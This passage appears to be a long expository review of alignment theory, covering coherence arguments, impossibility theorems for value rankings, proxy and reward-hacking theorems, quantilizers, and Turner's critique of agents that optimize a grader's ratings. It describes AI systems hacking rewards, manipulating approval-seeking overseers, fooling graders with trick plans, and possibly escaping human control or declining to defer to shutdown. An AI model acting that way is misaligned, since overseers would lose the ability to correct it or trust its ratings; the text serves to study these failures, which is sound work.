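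For an AI, the benefit of immunity may also be small. Someone can exploit a flaw in its preferences only if they know about the flaw, want to exploit it, and have the goods to trade. Fraud and threats work just as well on agents with flawless preferences. Immunity also takes resources to achieve. Calculating expected utilities over a detailed description of the world takes more computation than any system can perform, and the effort of making preferences consistent could instead go into, say, understanding the stock market. Bales concludes that developers probably won't make their systems fully immune.

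AI Impacts responds to Shah that coherence arguments still imply a force toward goal-directed behavior, even if they don't guarantee it. Reinforcement learning is one plausible source of that force, because a policy that pays $60 to end up where it started earns less reward than one that stays put. Bales likewise thinks that concern about exploitation will push systems toward maximizing expected utility, mostly in situations that they often meet or where somebody is likely to take advantage of them. According to *What are we assuming about utility functions?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, the pressure roughly grows with capability. The first human-level systems might then be only about as goal-directed as people are, while superintelligent ones might come much closer to maximizing a utility function. In that case, developers who rejected utility maximizers would also have to keep their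 alternative design from turning into one as they improved it.

It is also unclear what the force pushes toward. Someone can find a utility function for any behavior, as with the toy car that always turns left. Bales takes an agent that pays a penny to swap an apple for a banana, another to swap the banana for a carrot, and a third to get an apple back. An observer can say that it wanted a banana at time 1, a carrot at time 2 and an apple at time 3, and got each one. So the claim that an AI will maximize some utility function can't be used to predict its behavior unless someone limits which functions count. A commenter on the LessWrong post tried several limits, and none worked. Requiring a simple function excludes human values because they are complex. Requiring a function of the present state of the world also excludes them, because people care about the past too.

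Bales suggests basing the limits on how developers train AI today, or on the idea that successful agents tend to have simple goals. The first option makes the prediction depend on what people decide to build, which could change.

### Wei Dai's case for goal-directed systems

Shah accepts that a superintelligent system would probably be goal-directed by default, because goal-directed systems are economically efficient. But he argues that people could still choose one of the other designs he recommends, such as a system that interprets commands with common sense or a collection of AI services. He doesn't claim to know how to build these designs, only that nobody knows enough to reject the possibility. He also resists restating them as goals, such as "follow orders without doing anything people would judge crazy," because that makes it tempting to repeat the argument that a slightly wrong goal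 would be disastrous.

Wei Dai, another writer on AI safety, was about equally pessimistic about both approaches and gave three advantages of goal-directed systems. The first is the existing theory mentioned earlier. Shah replied that there probably isn't time for a formal solution and that an informal one will very likely do. Dai answered that theory also makes informal thinking less confused, and that he found corrigible agents (roughly, ones that let people correct them) very confusing to think about. Shah strongly agreed and called this the biggest downside of his approach.

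The second advantage Dai attributes to goal-directed agents is economic efficiency, which they provide "for free." The designers of an alternative have to achieve efficiency and safety at the same time, and competition may push them back toward something close to a goal-directed agent. Shah considered this significant, but noted that a chance of catastrophe also counts against a goal-directed system, so an alternative doesn't have to match its performance if everyone involved understands the risk.

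The third is that the alternatives mostly rely on humans to supervise the system, so they inherit human weaknesses. People's values drift, and people manipulate each other and cooperate badly. Shah objected that a goal has to come from humans too. Dai suggested a goal that refers to idealized humans, meaning what people would want if they were wiser and better informed. Real humans could perhaps choose to defer to those idealized humans, but Dai thought something might corrupt them before they did. Shah conceded that a goal-directed system might solve this problem and that it wasn't clear whether the alternatives could.

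The advantages Dai lists are reasons to expect that giving up goal-directed systems would sacrifice a lot, but none of them makes such systems inevitable. Dai claimed only that the two approaches were about equally unpromising.

### Principles that form a cycle

Peter Eckersley's *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* (2019) gives a moral reason for giving up utility functions. Its subtitle is "or why your AGI [artificial general intelligence] should not have a utility function." His argument applies to any system that ranks all outcomes in a single order and makes high-stakes decisions about people's lives.

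Kenneth Arrow's 1950 theorem, the best known about combining people's interests, shows that no voting method can turn individual rankings into a ranking for society while meeting a few reasonable conditions. The trouble on Alice, Bob and Carol's board is an example. Eckersley thinks AI systems may escape the theorem, because they might be able to compare how much different people care about something and might not need to guard against tactical voting. He is more worried about population ethics, which compares worlds with different numbers of people. The philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius has shown that several plausible principles in this field contradict each other. His simplest case uses four of them, illustrated here with invented numbers.

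| World | Who lives in it | Welfare |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 people | 100 each |
| 2 | the same 1,000 people, and a million others | 101 each for the 1,000, and 1 each for the others |
| 3 | 1,001,000 people | 2 each |
| 4 | 1,001,000 people | 3 each |

World 2 is at least as good as World 1, because making everyone better off and adding lives worth living doesn't make a world worse. World 3 is at least as good as World 2, because a large enough gain for the badly off majority, together with perfect equality, outweighs the loss to the well-off few. The principle guarantees only that this holds for some number of badly off people, and the example assumes that a million is enough. World 4 is better than World 3, because everyone in it is better off and they are all still equal. But World 1 is at least as good as World 4, because some population with excellent lives is at least as good as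 any number of people whose lives are barely worth living. By transitivity, World 1 would then be better than itself, so no complete and transitive ranking can satisfy all four principles.

Eckersley considers five responses. One is that present systems make only small decisions, but he replies that medical and bureaucratic software already makes trade-offs of this kind, and that small choices add up. Developers could instead have the system learn its objective from people, but people's judgments contain the same conflict, so a system that learned a complete ranking would still violate one of the principles. They could look for a better formula, such as a weighted sum of total and average welfare, but with a weighting that looks sensible today, the total would far outweigh the average once the population grew. They could also give up one of the principles, as some philosophers do, but Eckersley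 thinks it would be irresponsible to build that choice into a powerful system while people disagree so much about it.

He prefers the fifth response, which is to leave some comparisons undecided, and proves that at least two must be. Suppose the system leaves only the comparison between Worlds 1 and 4 undecided. It still ranks 4 above 3, 3 at least as high as 2, and 2 at least as high as 1, so by transitivity it must rank 4 above 1, which violates the principle about excellent lives. If the system also leaves the comparison between Worlds 1 and 2 undecided, that ranking no longer follows, and it can leave World 1 unranked against all the others.

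He proves a similar result for systems that assign probabilities to rankings. Any complete ranking violates at least one of the four principles, so the four probabilities of violation add up to at least 1, and one of them must be at least 1/4. With a cycle of *n* principles, one of the probabilities must be at least 1/*n*.

The proofs are sound but depend on the principles. Someone can keep a complete ranking by accepting that a huge population with lives barely worth living can be better than a small, very happy one. The proofs also don't show that undecided systems are safe. Eckersley conjectures that powerful agents with uncertain objectives won't try to disempower others unless those others probably threaten a wide range of objectives. He also admits that it is hard to say what a system should do when it can't rank its options. It might, for example, ask for supervision, do nothing or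 pick at random. A system that picks at random could lose its dollar in the egg example unless it also follows a policy like Thornley's.

### Several utility functions at once

Eckersley's subtitle overstates his theorem, because a system can represent incomplete preferences with a set of utility functions. It prefers one option to another only if every function in the set ranks that option higher. Two functions are enough for the four worlds. Both rank World 4 above World 3 and World 3 above World 2, but one puts World 1 at the top and the other at the bottom. Each function violates one principle, but the system as a whole leaves both undecided. So the theorem rules out a single complete ranking, but designers can keep utility functions and most of their mathematics.

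This also shows that incompleteness is limited as a safety measure. If every utility function in the set assigns higher utility to getting more resources, the system prefers getting them as firmly as an ordinary maximizer would.

*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) uses such sets for a system that learns what a person wants. In one example, the person judges options by two hidden functions. An option that scores 9.47 and 3.05 beats one that scores 7.25 and 1.79, because it scores higher on both. It neither beats nor loses to a third option that scores 9.1 and 8.88, because each scores higher on one function. A robot that observes enough choices can recover the two functions, up to changes of scale that leave the choices the same.

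The robot in their model may act, do nothing, or defer to the person, who can then switch it off. If the person is perfectly rational, the robot is always willing to defer. If the person makes mistakes, the robot stays under human control only if it accounts for its uncertainty about what the person wants. Benavoli and colleagues then show why incomplete preferences matter here. Developers of language models often ask people which of two answers is better and don't let them say that they can't compare the two. Someone forced to choose may pick one answer today and the other tomorrow. A robot that assumes complete preferences will mistake this for irrationality, which gives it less reason to defer.

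"Non-Archimedean" refers to utilities that can be infinitely larger than others. In practice, the system compares options by one function first and uses a second only to break ties. Benavoli and colleagues use this to rank obeying a shutdown instruction absolutely above the task. Their design gives up continuity, for which there is no money pump, because no improvement in the task justifies any risk of disobeying. It also gives up completeness, for which the money pump is disputed. The robot still aims to satisfy human preferences as well as it can, so they are repairing the maximizer rather than replacing it. But almost anything the robot does could slightly change the chance that it will disobey, so if it applied the priority rule strictly to probabilities, it might hardly ever consider the task.

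## Theorems about maximizing an imperfect objective

If capable systems do end up maximizing something, developers need to know how accurate the objective has to be. Several theorems are relevant, and most are discouraging. How discouraging depends on their assumptions, which vary a lot.

### Omitted attributes and reversed rankings

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a person who cares about several attributes of the world and a robot whose objective includes only some of them. More of any attribute is better, but resources are limited. In the paper's example, the designers of a content recommender care about ad revenue, quality of engagement, diversity and community well-being. True utility is the sum of the four, and the resource limit is that their squares can't add up to more than 100. The objective includes only revenue and engagement. Suppose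 these start at 3 each and the other two at 6.4 each, for a true utility of 18.8. As the system shifts resources toward revenue and engagement, true utility rises to 20, when all four are at 5, and then falls to 14.1, when diversity and well-being reach zero.

They prove that if such a process settles down, every unmentioned attribute ends at its minimum, because the robot can trade away any attribute still above its minimum for something that raises the robot's score. They also give a condition under which the person eventually ends up arbitrarily badly off. In *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth (2026) objects that the second result needs attributes that can fall very low, and that its condition excludes any utility function with a limit on how bad things can get. In one of Neth's examples, two attributes start at 2 each, and the robot raises one to 4.25 while the other drops to its minimum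 of 0. The person gains slightly, but would have lost if both had started at 3. Neth therefore proposes a different condition, which is that some unmentioned attribute is above its minimum today and any feasible world with that attribute at its minimum would be worse than today's. Under this condition, maximizing the proxy eventually does more harm than doing nothing, though the proof doesn't show how soon.

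*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) calls a proxy and a true reward hackable if they rank any two policies in opposite orders. Its example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Each clean room is worth 1, but the proxy leaves out the kitchen. If the robot either cleans a room or doesn't, the omission is harmless, because any gain on the proxy is at least 1 and leaving the kitchen dirty loses only 1. But the rewards become hackable if the robot can also act at random. Cleaning only the attic scores 1 on both rewards, while cleaning the kitchen for certain and the attic with probability 0.9 scores 0.9 on the proxy and 1.9 on the true reward.

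Skalse and colleagues prove that if a robot can use any randomized policy, such a reversal always exists unless the proxy ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does or one of the two is constant. With a finite list of policies, there is always a safe proxy that fits neither exception, apart from a degenerate case identified in *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026). That paper also proves a similar result for a system that has the right reward but a slightly wrong model of its environment. In that setting, a safe imperfect model may not exist even when the list of policies is finite.

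This is a very strict standard. A proxy fails it by misranking a single pair of policies, even a pair that no training run would come near, and Skalse and colleagues call their own definitions conservative. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) counts a system as reward hacking only if optimizing the proxy leaves it with less true reward than some base policy, such as typical human driving, so a proxy can misrank many pairs of policies and still pass.

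### One wrong rating

Cross and colleagues consider a system that has to pass a test before deployment. The world can be in any state in a finite set X. People rate each state between 0 and 1, and the system has its own ratings. The system passes if it disagrees with people on at most a fraction β of the states.

An optimizer here is a process that shifts probability toward states that a given value function rates highly. As its power k grows without limit, all the probability ends up on the top-rated states. One simple optimizer multiplies each state's initial probability by e^(k × rating) and rescales the results to sum to 1. A value function is catastrophic if every optimizer that pursues it drives the expected human rating to its lowest possible level as k grows without limit.

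In their example, an AI system controls two switches at a railway junction. Two trains are approaching and will crash if both turn. The last two columns show the results of applying the simple optimizer to the system's ratings, starting from equal probabilities.

| State | Human rating | System's rating | Probability at k = 0 | Probability at k = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both trains go straight | 0.9 | 0.9 | 25% | 25.9% |
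| Only train 2 turns | 0.7 | 0.7 | 25% | 3.5% |
| Only train 1 turns | 0.4 | 0.4 | 25% | 0.2% |
| Both turn and crash | 0.0 | 1.0 | 25% | 70.4% |

The average human rating is 0.5 at the start, 0.26 at k = 10 and 0.006 at k = 50. Yet the system agrees with people on three out of four states, so it passes any test with β of at least 1/4.

The general theorem is that if people rate no state as perfect, and don't rate all states the same, a catastrophic value function can pass the test exactly when β ≥ 1/|X|. One such function gives a rating of 1 to the state people rate lowest and keeps their ratings for every other state. It disagrees with people about only one state, but every optimizer ends up in that state because no other has a rating of 1. If β is smaller than 1/|X|, the test allows no disagreement. A junction with 20 switches has more than a million settings, so to rule out catastrophic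 functions the test would have to allow less than one error per million settings.

The result changes if people rate some states as perfect. A catastrophic value function then also has to misrate every perfect state, because otherwise a perfect state would tie for first place and some optimizer would choose it. If half the states are perfect and people use at least three different ratings, a test could allow errors on half the states and still exclude every catastrophic value function. It wouldn't exclude every dangerous one, because a value function is catastrophic only if all its optimizers do badly, and somebody could build one that does badly even when others do well.

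Cross and colleagues also consider a continuous world, where two ratings count as disagreeing only if they differ by more than some tolerance. Some catastrophic value function passes the test however strict it is. The system's ratings can match people's almost everywhere but spike at the state people rate lowest, and the spike can be too thin for the test to detect. In a third model, the system's objective includes every attribute people care about but weights them differently than people do. A restaurant's AI system might have an objective that includes both meals served and customer satisfaction, yet still give up satisfaction entirely to serve more meals. This result extends the work of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, who considered only objectives that leave attributes out.

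All of these theorems show that a catastrophic value function could pass the test, but they don't show that training is likely to produce one. Cross and colleagues say the spike isn't particularly natural, and they expect the most natural value functions that pass a strong test to be well aligned. Estimating the probability of catastrophe would require an additional assumption about which errors training makes.

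Suppose a junction has a million settings and people rate none above 0.9. If the system replaces the rating of one randomly chosen setting with a random number between 0 and 1, the chance that it picks the worst setting and rates it above 0.9 is one in ten million. If it misrates 1% of the settings this way, about 1,000 get mistaken ratings above 0.9, and the top-rated setting is almost certainly one of them. The optimizer then in effect picks a setting at random, which is a disaster if most settings cause crashes. Real errors aren't random in this way, so measurements of over-optimization in trained models are better evidence about the likelihood of failure than an existence proof is.

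### How many bits a safe objective takes

Marklund and colleagues prove a theorem about how much information a designer has to give the system. A true reward function r\* scores each outcome by its value to the designer. The designer gives the system a proxy r̂, which also scores outcomes. The system then learns everything about its environment and picks the policy with the highest expected proxy reward.

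Marklund and colleagues compare this system with an uninformed policy and an uninformed objective. An uninformed policy contains no information about the environment or the designer's wishes. For example, a humanoid robot controlled by an untrained network would probably fall over and lie there, which is useless but harmless. An uninformed objective is a random goal. A superintelligent robot that maximized a random function of its camera images might change the world beyond recognition. The safety threshold V† lies between the value of the best uninformed policy and the much lower value of pursuing the best uninformed objective. They call any performance below V† catastrophic.

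To stay above the threshold, the proxy must carry at least this many bits of information about the true reward:

(1/p) × [V† log₂(V†/b) + (1 − V†) log₂((1 − V†)/(1 − b))]

Here b is a baseline term, the average true reward from pursuing the best uninformed objective, plus half its standard deviation. The attainability p is the chance that a capable system could bring about one particular outcome if it tried, averaged over the environments it might be in. If this chance differs between outcomes, p is the highest one.

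The expression in brackets roughly reflects how hard it is to pick out one safe outcome. The designer has to do this many times because nobody knows in advance which outcomes will turn out to be possible. If each outcome has a one-in-a-billion chance of being possible, the designer needs a contingency plan that lists about a billion safe outcomes.

With V† = 0.5 and b = 0.01, the expression in brackets equals 0.5 × log₂ 50 + 0.5 × log₂ 0.505, or about 2.33 bits. If p is one in a billion, the designer must supply at least 2.33 billion bits, about 290 megabytes.

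Marklund and colleagues call the required amount of information prohibitive, but 290 megabytes is only about the plain text of several hundred books. Developers train language models on far more text than that, though only some of it bears on what people want. Other inputs give very different answers:

| Threshold V† | Baseline b | Attainability p | Minimum information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.01 | one in a thousand | 290 bytes |
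| 0.1 | 0.01 | one in a billion | 26 megabytes |
| 0.5 | 0.01 | one in a billion | 290 megabytes |
| 0.5 | 0.0001 | one in a billion | 710 megabytes |
| 0.5 | 0.01 | one in 10¹⁵ | 290 terabytes |

Making the baseline a hundred times smaller multiplies the requirement by only about 2.4, while making attainability a million times smaller multiplies it by a million. So the conclusion depends mostly on p, which nobody has measured.

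Marklund and colleagues suggest larger numbers for a coding agent that maintains the software for an electricity grid. An outcome in their example is the whole future record of prompts, data and logs. They suggest that specifying one might take terabytes, and that the contingency plan might need millions or billions of terabytes. But picking out some acceptable record can take far less information than describing a particular one. If one record in 100 is acceptable, fewer than seven bits are enough. For the expression in brackets to reach a terabyte at a threshold of 0.5, b would have to be around 1 divided by 2 to the power of 16 trillion, which means that hardly any of the outcomes a system might stumble on would be acceptable.

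### Rewards that go together and objectives that change

The theorem assumes that the rewards of different outcomes are independent. If the designer says that a year without blackouts is good, the system learns nothing about a year that differs only in one log entry. Human preferences aren't like this, as Marklund and colleagues acknowledge. They prove a second version in which outcomes fall into known clusters and every outcome in a cluster has the same reward. The formula stays the same, except that p is now the chance of reaching any outcome in a given cluster.

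They argue that this helps little because similar outcomes should be about equally attainable. If one outcome in a cluster is impossible, the others probably are too, and p stays tiny. This holds if whatever makes one outcome impossible applies to the whole cluster. But suppose a cluster contains a trillion different records of a year without blackouts, each with an independent one-in-a-billion chance of being possible. At least one is then almost certainly possible, so p is close to 1 and the requirement drops from 2.3 billion bits to 2.3 bits. Real clusters presumably fall somewhere in between. To use the theorem, a designer would have to find out where. "The grid stays up" seems much easier to attain than any exact log file.

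The other main assumption is that the objective is fixed before the system learns about its environment, which is why the designer needs a contingency plan. If the designer could answer questions later, they would have to judge only outcomes that turned out to be possible. If one possible outcome in 100 were acceptable, a system that proposed them one at a time would need about 100 yes-or-no answers on average to find an acceptable one.

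This is why online preference learning, described earlier, continually revises the objective. The system can learn from the designer's feedback and answers, and from clues in the environment about what the designer wants. Marklund and colleagues recommend research on this method but leave open when it would prevent catastrophe. The method works only if the designer can recognize a bad outcome from its description and the system keeps asking and accepts the answers.

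Some results are positive. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that a person in their model can gain from the robot by changing its objective at intervals. In their method, the robot trades the attribute that currently matters least for the one that matters most and holds the others constant. Neth replies that someone who could measure how much every attribute matters in every state would hardly need a proxy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) has a more modest theorem, that when human feedback is used to correct a proxy, the policy that maximizes the corrected proxy earns at least as much true reward as a reference policy. Such a proxy isn't hackable by the definition in *Correlated Proxies*, even though it may still misrank many other policies.

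### The right amount of optimization

The other mitigation Marklund and colleagues discuss is limiting the system's capability. They prove that, however few bits the designer conveys, some proxy and some level of optimization pressure let the system outperform every uninformed policy, a result they call Goldilocks' Law. It requires only that the best uninformed policies have some chance of performing differently from one another in the actual environment.

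The limited system chooses a probability for each policy. It maximizes λ times the expected proxy reward, minus a penalty for moving away from a starting distribution, so a larger λ means more pressure to increase the proxy reward. Developers apply a similar limit when they keep a language model close to its pretrained version, and they can also limit optimization by stopping training early.

The text generator described earlier, whose rare third answer has the highest reward but the lowest acceptability, is a typical case. With the penalty, each answer's probability is its usual probability multiplied by e^(λ × reward) and rescaled.

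| λ | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 | Average acceptability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 49% | 49% | 2% | 0.74 |
| 30 | 92% | 1% | 7% | 0.86 |
| 100 | 77% | 0% | 23% | 0.78 |
| 300 | 6% | 0% | 94% | 0.43 |

At first, more pressure mostly replaces the second answer with the first, which is an improvement. Later it replaces the first with the third.

The theorem proves that a good λ exists but doesn't show how to find it. The proxy reward rises with each row of the table, so a developer who watches only the reward won't see the turning point. Neth suggests "chill optimization": optimizing a proxy until things start to get worse, then stopping and building a better proxy. This requires only a rough sense of whether things are improving. Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, argue that nobody can locate the breaking point in advance and that a general-purpose system pushed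 past it could permanently escape human control. They conclude that developers need a principled limit on optimization. Neth's method suits a recommender that slowly makes its users miserable, but it doesn't help if the first noticeable harm is irreversible.

### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor's quantilizer limits optimization with a guarantee. It starts from a base distribution over actions, such as how likely a person would be to take each one. It ranks the actions by expected utility according to its proxy, keeps the top fraction q of the distribution, and samples from that fraction in proportion to the base probabilities. With q = 0.01 and a human base distribution, it samples from the 1% of the person's likely behavior that ranks highest on the proxy.

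The guarantee follows from a lemma in Carey's *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (2019). If D(a) is the base probability of an action, the quantilizer takes that action with probability at most D(a)/q. Let c(a) be any cost that is never negative, including one the designers haven't thought of. The quantilizer's expected cost is at most the sum of c(a) × D(a)/q over all actions, which is 1/q times the expected cost of the base distribution. If an action drawn from the base distribution has a one-in-a-million risk of disaster, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 has a risk of at most one in 10,000. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) reports that Taylor also proved that quantilization is the best of the strategies that keep costs this low.

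For the text generator, q = 0.5 keeps all 2 of the third answer's percentage points and 48 of the first answer's 49. The quantilizer therefore gives the first answer 96% of the time, and average acceptability is 0.88. With q = 0.02, it always gives the third answer. Someone still has to choose q well, but the cap holds no matter how wrong the rewards are. The penalty in the previous table has no such cap. Suppose an action has a base probability of one in a million and is mistakenly given a reward one point higher than any other. At λ = 30, the penalized system multiplies the action's relative weight by at least e³⁰, about ten trillion, and is almost certain to take it. A quantilizer with q = 0.5 takes it at most two times in a million.

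One objection to the cauldron robot that accepted any plan above a threshold was that it might build a maximizer to do the job. The cap also makes this rare for the quantilizer, because people who fill cauldrons hardly ever build maximizers.

Repeated choices weaken the guarantee. Suppose a disaster takes five unusual steps, each with a base probability of one in 100, so ordinary behavior leads to it one time in ten billion. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 that picks each step separately could make every step certain, because it can multiply each step's probability by up to 100. If it picks whole five-step plans instead, it can multiply the disaster's probability by at most 100 overall, which limits the risk to one in 100 million. But it then selects from the top 1% only once instead of five times. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends quantilization to repeated decisions, assuming that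 costs are independent, and gives an efficient algorithm.

The guarantee also depends on how safe the base distribution is. If ordinary actions have a 1% chance of disaster, q = 0.01 permits a 100% chance. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares quantilization to taking a random apple from a large heap with one rotten apple, which is safer than searching for the most extreme apple. It then asks where a trusted base distribution would come from. Human behavior is an obvious candidate for familiar tasks, but a worse one for a system with abilities people lack, because nobody has acted with those abilities.

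The cap also reduces performance, because it applies to very good actions as much as to disastrous ones. If only one in a billion plans that a human might propose would cure a disease, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 finds such a plan at most once in ten million attempts. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, predicts that methods that optimize less strongly will lose too much performance to be worthwhile. It describes limiting how far ahead a system is trained to plan more favorably, because this needn't reduce performance over shorter periods.

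Carey tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks: driving a car over a hill, making a one-legged robot hop, and playing video pinball. Each task had a flawed proxy. The hopping robot, for example, was rewarded for leaning forward, and a system trained to maximize that reward leaned until it fell. Quantilizers trained on human demonstrations did better than the maximizers on all three tasks. But a quantilizer was substantially better than plain imitation of the demonstrations only at hopping, with q = 0.01, and somewhat worse at the other two. The theory had given the most reason to expect success at pinball, the only task with a guarantee. Carey notes that the trained networks only approximate a quantilizer and learn from a sample of human play, so the guarantee doesn't fully apply to them.

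### Is limited optimization a new design?

By the strict definition, a quantilizer isn't an explicit utility maximizer, because it doesn't pick the highest-scoring action. The theorems in this area don't cover it either, because Cross and colleagues let optimizing power grow without limit, and the system that Marklund and colleagues prove catastrophic picks the best policy outright. But how strongly a quantilizer optimizes depends on its parameter q. At q = 1 it imitates the base distribution, and as q approaches 0 it becomes a maximizer over every action that the base distribution includes. The permitted risk grows as q shrinks, with no threshold at which the failure argument starts to apply.

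Someone who regards quantilization as a repair keeps improving the proxy and uses q to limit the harm from its remaining errors. Those who see it as a new design will worry more about the base distribution, which has to include useful actions and almost no disastrous ones. People may find such a distribution easier to provide than an accurate proxy, since they can demonstrate ordinary behavior without writing down everything they value.

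A quantilizer's limit on risk is easy to loosen. A developer whose quantilizer is losing to a competitor's system can lower q without rebuilding anything, and each tenfold reduction permits ten times the risk.

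## Agents that search for highly rated plans

A quantilizer still searches for high scores, only less hard. Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, thinks designers shouldn't build agents around such a search at all. In a series of essays from 2022, he argues against two designs. In one, an actor proposes plans, aiming only to find the one that a grader rates highest. The grader can be any procedure, human or learned, that scores plans. The other design has a fixed utility function and picks the best of all possible plans, as AIXI, a theoretical agent with unlimited computing power, would. Both designs need ratings that are reliable for every plan the agent could think of. Turner calls such designs doomed and asks researchers to give them up, which makes his essays about as clear an example of ruling out a design as alignment theory contains.

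### A child who wants good ratings

Turner and Garrett Baker tell a story about a mother whose son keeps getting into trouble at school. Suppose she can choose what he cares about. She could make him care either about plans that she would rate as hard-working and well-behaved, or about hard work and good behavior themselves.

At first, both versions of the boy study. Then the boy who wants good ratings learns that his mother has a crush on the gym teacher, so his model of her rates plans that involve being near the gym slightly higher. Once he is far more intelligent than she is, he discovers that if he wrote certain symbols on a blackboard and tilted his head at the right angle, the model would return ten million instead of the usual eight or nine. His mother gave him exactly the motivation she intended, and he still ends up looking for flaws in her judgment. The boy who cares about hard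 work can also make mistakes, but he has no reason to write the symbols.

Keeping the boy away from his mother can't solve this, because the rating comes from his mental model of her. An agent could similarly want plans that Albert Einstein would have rated highly, even though it could never meet him.

The argument also doesn't depend on how complex human values are. Turner thinks someone who only wanted diamonds would have much the same problem. A formula that counts the diamonds in existence 100 years from now favors diamonds that last just long enough to be counted. A panel of enhanced humans could spend 5,000 years judging each plan, but some sequence of commands might impair their thinking and make them write down a huge number.

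Evan Hubinger pointed out an exception. A grader can't be fooled if it gives 1 to a single, fully specified plan and 0 to everything else. Turner agreed and narrowed his claim to plans that people couldn't have specified themselves, which are the ones they would want a superhuman planner for.

### The optimizer's curse

The story relies on a statistical effect that Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, described for ordinary business decisions. The article *Optimizer's curse* quotes their example of three options that are all worth zero. An analyst estimates the value of each, with normally distributed errors that have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1. Each estimate is unbiased, but the highest of the three is too high by 0.85 on average, because it is the one with the most positive error.

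The effect grows with the number of options. *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function* (Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues, 2024) gives the formula (0.2069 ln(ln *n*) + 0.942)⁴ for the average of the largest of *n* such errors. The top-rated plan is overrated by about 1.5 among 10 worthless plans, 3.2 among 1,000, and 4.9 among a million.

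Overrating doesn't by itself make a search harmful. Suppose the plans' true values and the rating errors are independent and both follow a standard normal distribution. On average, half of the top plan's rating is then real value and half is error, so searching more plans still finds better ones. Now suppose that one plan in a million is a trick plan, rated 20 but worth −100.

| Plans searched | Average true value of the top-rated plan, without trick plans | Chance of finding a trick plan | Average true value, with trick plans |
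|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.1 | 0.001% | 1.1 |
| 1,000 | 2.3 | 0.1% | 2.2 |
| 1,000,000 | 3.4 | 63% | −62 |

The danger comes from rare plans with enormous errors, and depends on how common those plans are and how large their errors are. The example assumes a search that samples plans at random. An actor that understands the grader could search directly for plans that fool it, and would then find them much sooner.

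Smith and Winkler's remedy is to be more skeptical of high estimates. In this example, an analyst who halved every rating would be right on average about ordinary plans, but the trick plan's rating would fall from 20 to 10 and still be the highest. Turner argues more generally that the correction assumes the analyst knows how the errors are distributed, and that a wide enough search will find the cases where that assumption is wrong.

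### What the argument excludes

Turner is about 95% confident that nobody will train a grader that is secure against an actor of similar intelligence, and about 90% confident even if the grader is somewhat smarter. He therefore rules out several well-known proposals:

- Approval-directed agents, Christiano's alternative to explicit maximizers, if they have a rich set of actions. An agent that can output three paragraphs of English has room to manipulate the overseer whose approval it seeks, while one with a handful of possible actions mostly doesn't.
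- Amplification, in which AI assistants help a human overseer judge better, if the trained agent ultimately wants the overseer's high ratings.
- Agents that optimize the verdict of an idealized judge, such as a simulation of a wiser humanity asked about each plan.

Turner's argument supports Yudkowsky's reply to Christiano that approval-directed agents would be maximizers too. In *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem*, Turner extends his verdict to every approach that aims an agent at a robust grading scheme.

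He also warns against trying to repair the design by making the grader smarter whenever the actor gets smarter. Judging a plan is usually easier than inventing one, but that advantage can disappear when the actor knows how the grader works and designs plans to exploit it. Quantilizing is another proposed repair, but he doubts that anyone has a suitable base distribution for it.

### An agent that wants diamonds

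Turner's alternative is an agent like the boy who cares about hard work. Turner describes values as influences on decisions that become active in certain situations. Someone who values candy has thousands of small habits, such as reaching for candy when they see it and planning a trip to the store when they are hungry. If they lose the habit of salivating at the word "candy," they still value candy. A single error matters much more in a utility function that an agent maximizes over all plans, because one badly overrated plan can decide what the agent does.

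Such an agent can still plan, and it can think about how to plan. Turner sketches a diamond-making agent that starts with no plan, generates a few changes at a time, and accepts a change if it predicts that the change will lead to more diamonds. Before starting a long search, the agent can consider whether that kind of search tends to lead to diamonds.

An agent that cared about true value and knew the numbers in the table would search 1,000 plans rather than a million, because it would expect a true value of 2.2 instead of −62. An agent that cared about ratings would search the million, because the average top rating rises from about 4.6 to about 15. Both agents can make errors, but only the first has a reason to avoid them. To act on that reason, it needs to know roughly how often trick plans occur, which a real agent would have to learn without falling for one.

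### A training signal and an agent's goal

Turner objects to agents that want high ratings, but not to using graders in training. In a related essay he argues that people often confuse the two. In policy gradient methods, a common family of training algorithms, the reward determines how the algorithm adjusts the network, and it strengthens whatever computations led to well-rewarded actions. The trained agent may therefore not want reward at all, even though textbooks describe reinforcement learning as learning to maximize a reward signal.

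Suppose a trainer presses a reward button whenever a robot puts trash in a can. The robot's network is processing trash at those moments, so training strengthens habits such as grabbing any trash in view. Later the robot learns what the button does and could press it itself. But it can also predict that doing so would train it to press the button and leave trash on the floor, so if it cares about putting trash away, it has a reason not to press it.

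One reply is that training selects agents that earn a lot of reward, so it should eventually produce agents that want reward. Turner answers that evolution selected humans for passing on their genes, but most people care about other things. Selection also can't distinguish between goals that are always achieved together. If an agent gets reward exactly when it reaches a certain place, and that place contains the only red object, then training equally favors wanting reward, wanting to reach the place and wanting red objects.

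The post *When is reward ever the optimization target* reports an objection from the writer Gwern, who argues that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. The strongest cases are systems that search for high-value moves as they run, such as the game-playing program AlphaZero. Turner had limited his claim mainly to policy gradient methods without such a search, and he accepts that AIXI would pursue reward. He suspects that whether a system pursues reward depends on how much of its computation is search at run time. He also said in 2022 that he hadn't analyzed reinforcement learning that starts from a language model, which is how developers now train most leading systems.

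### Planning, competition and cults

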